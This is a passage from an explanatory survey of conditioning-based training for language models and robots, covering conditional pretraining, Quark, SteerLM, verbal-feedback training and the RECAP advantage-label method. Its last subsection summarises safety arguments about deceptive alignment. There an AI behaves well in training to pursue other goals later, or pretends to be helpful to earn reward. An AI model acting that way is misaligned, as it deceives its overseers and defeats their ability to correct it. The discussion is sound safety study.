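Luo and Zhu (2026) object to the relabelling itself in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, a related method often used to train language models, compare an action's probability under the new policy with its probability when the agent took it. Suppose the agent took the short road with probability 0.4 for a target of 8, and the trip returned 3. After relabelling, the program would look up the probability of the short road for a target of 3, which might be 0.9. The ratio would then be 2.25 even if the policy hadn't changed. Luo and Zhu therefore remove the relabelling and fine-tune with reinforcement learning gradients alone, so they use return-conditioned supervised learning only in the first stage of training.

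## Does the method carry over to language models and large robot policies?

A language model can learn from labelled text much as Decision Transformer learns from labelled trajectories. This worked well in experiments with small models, but developers of large language models now mostly use reinforcement learning. The idea has had more success with robots, in a version that replaces the return with an estimate of how good each action was.

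### When a classifier supplies the reward

The environments in earlier sections supplied their own rewards, but text from the web has none, so a human rater, a classifier or a *reward model* (a network that predicts human ratings) has to score it. Text suits return conditioning well in one respect, because writing a word always adds that word to the text. Luck in the environment therefore can't inflate a score, though the score itself can still be wrong.

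Suppose 10% of the sentences in a dataset are offensive, and a classifier detects 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 sentences, it labels 875 "good", and 20 of those are offensive. A model that learns these data perfectly will write an offensive sentence 2.3% of the time when the user asks for "good" text. More data labeled the same way won't help, because the model already reproduces the "good" sentences accurately, including the offensive ones. Testing the model with the same classifier won't reveal the problem either, because the classifier misses these kinds of sentences.

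### Marking good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used such labels in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. They call the method *conditional training* and compare it to Decision Transformer. A program puts a "good" marker before each sentence or line of code whose score reaches a threshold, and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns to predict the marked text, and the user later begins the prompt with the "good" marker. Marking sentences worked much better than marking whole documents.

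The model also learns to predict the markers, so it could generate the "bad" marker halfway through a text and continue with bad text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) prevents this by setting the probability of the "bad" marker to zero during generation.

The experiments covered three automatically scored tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following the standard style guide for Python code. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Conditional training cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. However, the same program labelled the training text and scored the results, so its mistakes would not show up in this figure.

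Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four alternatives. One filtered out low-scoring documents, and another lowered the probability of words in bad sentences. The other two gave more weight to sentences with a high reward or advantage. No alternative beat conditional training on both score and general ability in any of the three tasks. The researchers measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model.

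Filtering was the strongest alternative to conditional training. It scored best on Python style, but it reduced general ability the most on both the Python style and personal information tasks. Discarding bad examples therefore did more harm here than on the simulated robots, where filtered cloning roughly matched Decision Transformer. On programming problems, however, filtering and both weighting methods did at least as well as conditional training.

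Using the labels from the start also helped. On personal information, conditional pretraining scored 0.0013, where lower is better. Models that used feedback only for the second half of training scored 0.0018, and those that used it only for the last tenth scored 0.0023. Korbak and colleagues then had another language model write prompts to provoke bad output. Models trained conditionally resisted these prompts better than models trained the ordinary way, but their scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

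These experiments don't show how conditional training compares with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to score highly on a reward model. Korbak and colleagues tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but left it out because the results were worse than those from supervised fine-tuning. They report that Google reduced offensive output from PaLM 2, a 2023 model, by adding markers to only a fraction of its pretraining data.

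### Reward groups and attribute scores

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combined reward markers with repeated data collection, as in upside-down reinforcement learning. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts, and a reward function scores them. A program then sorts everything written so far into five equal-sized groups by score and gives each group its own marker. The model learns to reproduce each text from its prompt and marker, with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. It then writes new text using the top group's marker.

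That marker always stands for the best fifth of the collection, so the user doesn't need to choose a numerical target. As the collection improves, the same marker stands for better text.

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO for making GPT-2 less toxic. The first two rows show the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, and lower values suggest more fluent text.

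| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, prompts like those in training | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Toxic text, story-writing prompts | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity, prompts like those in training | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Perplexity, story-writing prompts | 13.0 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

A Google service supplied both the reward and the toxicity figures, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects some social biases. Human raters saw a smaller difference. On prompts like those in training, they judged Quark less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO less toxic in 12%, although Lu and colleagues claim Quark beat every baseline. On the story prompts, they judged Quark less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO in 8%.

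*SteerLM*, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, conditions a language model on several scores at once. As *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes it, a network learns to rate replies from 0 to 4 on attributes such as correctness and toxicity, and then labels a large dataset. The language model learns to write each reply from the prompt and the reply's ratings. A user can then ask for "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0". In *HelpSteer* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter network supplied the ratings for a 70-billion-parameter language model.

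As with Decision Transformer, the output may not match the request. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM does not explicitly enforce the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 therefore samples several replies to each request and trains the model towards those that match better according to the rating network. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found a different problem in its own version of SteerLM, which drifted far from the model it started from and had very high perplexity. That version used different feedback and training from the original SteerLM, so the finding may not apply to the original.

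### Written feedback and reinforcement learning

A single score can hide important differences between replies. A correct but repetitive reply and a concise one full of typing errors may both score 0.8. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore conditions the model on written comments. The model learns to reproduce each reply from the prompt and the comment the reply received. At test time, the user supplies the praise that the reply should earn. In a second stage, the model writes replies to prompts paired with such praise, receives new comments and trains again.

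With unlimited data, the policy for a prompt x and a comment c is

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · P(c | x, o)

where o is the reply and π_ref is the original model. This is the reweighting formula for return conditioning, with a comment in place of the return. Luo and colleagues show that, for positive feedback c⁺, the same policy maximises

E[log P(c⁺ | x, o)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Conditioning corresponds to a reinforcement learning objective with a penalty, at one fixed strength, for departing from the original model.

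Suppose the original model gives a good answer 10% of the time, and raters praise 90% of good answers and 10% of poor ones. As in the second one-step problem discussed earlier, conditioning raises the share of good answers to 50%. If a developer halves the KL penalty, the optimal policy gives good answers 90% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the penalty approaches zero. Being able to adjust the penalty is one possible reason to prefer reinforcement learning. It matters less when a program can check every answer, because if only correct answers get praise, conditioning removes all the wrong ones.

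Luo and colleagues report that their method matched or beat both GRPO and a method that trains only on selected replies. They describe these as pilot experiments, so the results don't establish that written feedback works better for large commercial models.

Reinforcement learning remains the usual choice for training language models. Luo and colleagues call numerical rewards the prevailing standard for training them in alignment and reasoning. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers sequence-modelling methods under planning and offline learning, and language models in chapters on RLHF and reasoning models. Researchers still use conditioning to control what a model writes about or how it writes. *Steerable by Design* (2026), for example, conditions a language model on concepts and uses a SteerLM-style list of attributes as a baseline.

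### Advantage labels for robots

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained such a model. Their method, *RECAP*, gives the model a label based on each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected.

The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. To improve it on a particular task, Amin and colleagues repeat these steps:

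1. The robot attempts the task. A person records whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns to predict the return from the images and the instruction. Each step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large extra amount, so in successful attempts the return reflects the number of steps left.
3. A program uses the value function V to compute the advantage of each recorded action.
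4. The robot policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the images, the instruction and a line of text. The text is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.

When the robot works on its own, its input always includes "Advantage: positive". The advantage of the action at step t is

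A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊N₋₁ + V(oₜ₊N) − V(oₜ)

where o is what the robot observes and N is the number of steps over which the formula counts actual rewards.

RECAP is a hybrid because it uses a value function to judge actions and conditional supervised learning to train the policy. It trains the value function directly on observed returns, without Bellman backups, though *ExToken* (2026) classifies RECAP as offline reinforcement learning. Conditioning on advantages goes back to RCP-A in 2019.

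The two operators' courier log shows what an advantage label can fix. A return label judges an action partly by what the operator did afterwards. The short road has a lower return than the long road only because the operator who took it then chose the detour. A value function trained on the log gives the depot a value of 4.2 and the junction a value of 7. With N = 1, the advantages at the depot are

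- short road: −1 + 7 − 4.2 = 1.8
- long road: −4 + 7 − 4.2 = −1.2

At the junction, the bridge has a positive advantage and the detour has a negative one. If the threshold is zero, the policy therefore stitches the short road and the bridge together into the best route. If N is 2, the formula includes the rewards of the whole trip, so it has the same fault as the return label. The short road's advantage falls to −1.2, and the long road's rises to 0.8.

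With advantage labels, the user also doesn't have to choose a target return, because "better than expected" applies in every situation. The value function averages over luck that comes after the N steps, although luck within those steps can still affect the label.

But the values describe past behaviour rather than the best possible behaviour. In the earlier four-state problem, the better route leads through s₂, but the behaviour policy averages about 0.11 points from s₂ and 0.5 from s₃, so the first round of labels would favour s₃. Further rounds help only if the robot keeps trying the better route. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their value estimates are less optimal than those of a Q-function that learns from other policies' data, but they found them simple and highly reliable.

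### Laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots. *Throughput* is the number of successful completions per hour, so it measures both speed and reliability. The comparisons below are with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up 50% after two rounds; success rate above 90% |
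| Fold a button-up shirt, after training on 11 kinds of laundry | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success rate above 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled after two rounds; about 90% success at folding and labelling |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 97% success after two rounds |

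Each round used a modest amount of new data. The ordinary T-shirt task used 300 attempts and the collar task used 600, all without human corrections. The box task used 600 attempts without human help and 360 with it. Its throughput fell after the first round, then rose in the second. In a separate demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

New data alone might explain such gains, so Amin and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and advantage-weighted regression on the data from the T-shirt and shorts task. Advantage-weighted regression imitates actions with a high advantage more strongly and largely ignores the rest. Both methods had far lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the model trained with demonstrations. This is good evidence that the labels helped, but it comes from one task and the company's own versions of the other two methods. PPO was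 also at a disadvantage with a fixed collection of older data, because it normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy. None of these comparisons includes a policy conditioned on the plain return, so they don't measure how much better the advantage label is than a return label.

RECAP also depends on people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Its exploration is simple, relying on random variation in the robot's actions and human corrections to find new solutions.

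*RePO-VLA* (2026) later compared its method, which trains on recoveries from deliberately induced mistakes, with an open-source reproduction of RECAP. Both methods used the same base model and equal budgets of recovery data. But the comparison left out RECAP's repeated data collection, and the methods trained on different mixtures of ordinary and recovery data. The paper concludes that the results don't show that either method is better overall.

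### Is asking for high reward safer than optimising for it?

Conditioning also interests some AI safety researchers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that getting good output by conditioning a predictive model may be safer than training a system to seek reward. Its main example of conditioning is a prompt. A marker for high reward is similar, because it gives the model information about a text and the model predicts the rest.

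Hubinger and colleagues base their argument on how a language model learns in pretraining. The training objective scores each prediction for its own accuracy, so it gives the model no direct incentive to make a worse prediction now for a later benefit. The main danger they want to avoid is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A system can do this only if it has long-term goals and understands its own situation. Predicting text gives a model little reason to develop either at first, although Hubinger and colleagues expect that understanding its situation would eventually help it predict better.

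RLHF might still produce a predictor that behaves as if its prompt included a condition such as "a very helpful assistant wrote this". Hubinger and colleagues call this the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* and consider it plausible but uncertain. RLHF might instead produce an agent that pursues reward, possibly by deception. Developers could look for a safer condition for a predictor, but changing the condition might not change an agent's goal. They would also find it very hard to tell which of the two they had.

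Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which RLHF could produce such an agent. A model that predicts people needs some ability to represent planning, and training could lead the model to use that ability to choose its own actions. Or the condition that earns high reward may be so complex that a network can more easily encode a simple goal and work out what earns reward. A prompt avoids this second problem by supplying the condition from outside, but a reward marker only partly avoids it, because the network still has to learn what the marker means.

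Luo and colleagues narrow the disagreement by showing that, with the right KL penalty, conditioning and reinforcement learning have the same ideal policy. Any difference in safety must then come from how training reaches that policy and what it creates inside the network. A weaker penalty also allows larger departures from the original model, and conditioning can move in the same direction if the user strengthens the label's effect. Amin and colleagues warn that strengthening it too much can make a robot's movements aggressive.

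Hubinger and colleagues also raise objections to conditioning itself. A user can only condition on observations. If the user asks for a camera image of a diamond in its vault, the image could come from a screen that a thief has placed in front of the camera. Likewise, a high reward only shows that the scorer rated the text highly. A reward for helpfulness might select "an AI pretending to be helpful" instead of a helpful one. The model might also predict the output of a malign AI system. Asking it to predict humans reduces this risk but limits its abilities to those of some conceivable human.

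Another objection applies to most of the methods in this section. Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about fine-tuning when the data depend on the model's own outputs, and they regard training on its highest-reward outputs as essentially the same as reinforcement learning. Quark, RECAP and the second stage of Luo and colleagues' method all train on the model's own attempts, though they differ from training only on the best outputs because they also keep poor attempts and label them as poor. The safety argument applies more clearly to the conditional pretraining of Korbak and colleagues, which adds labels to existing text.
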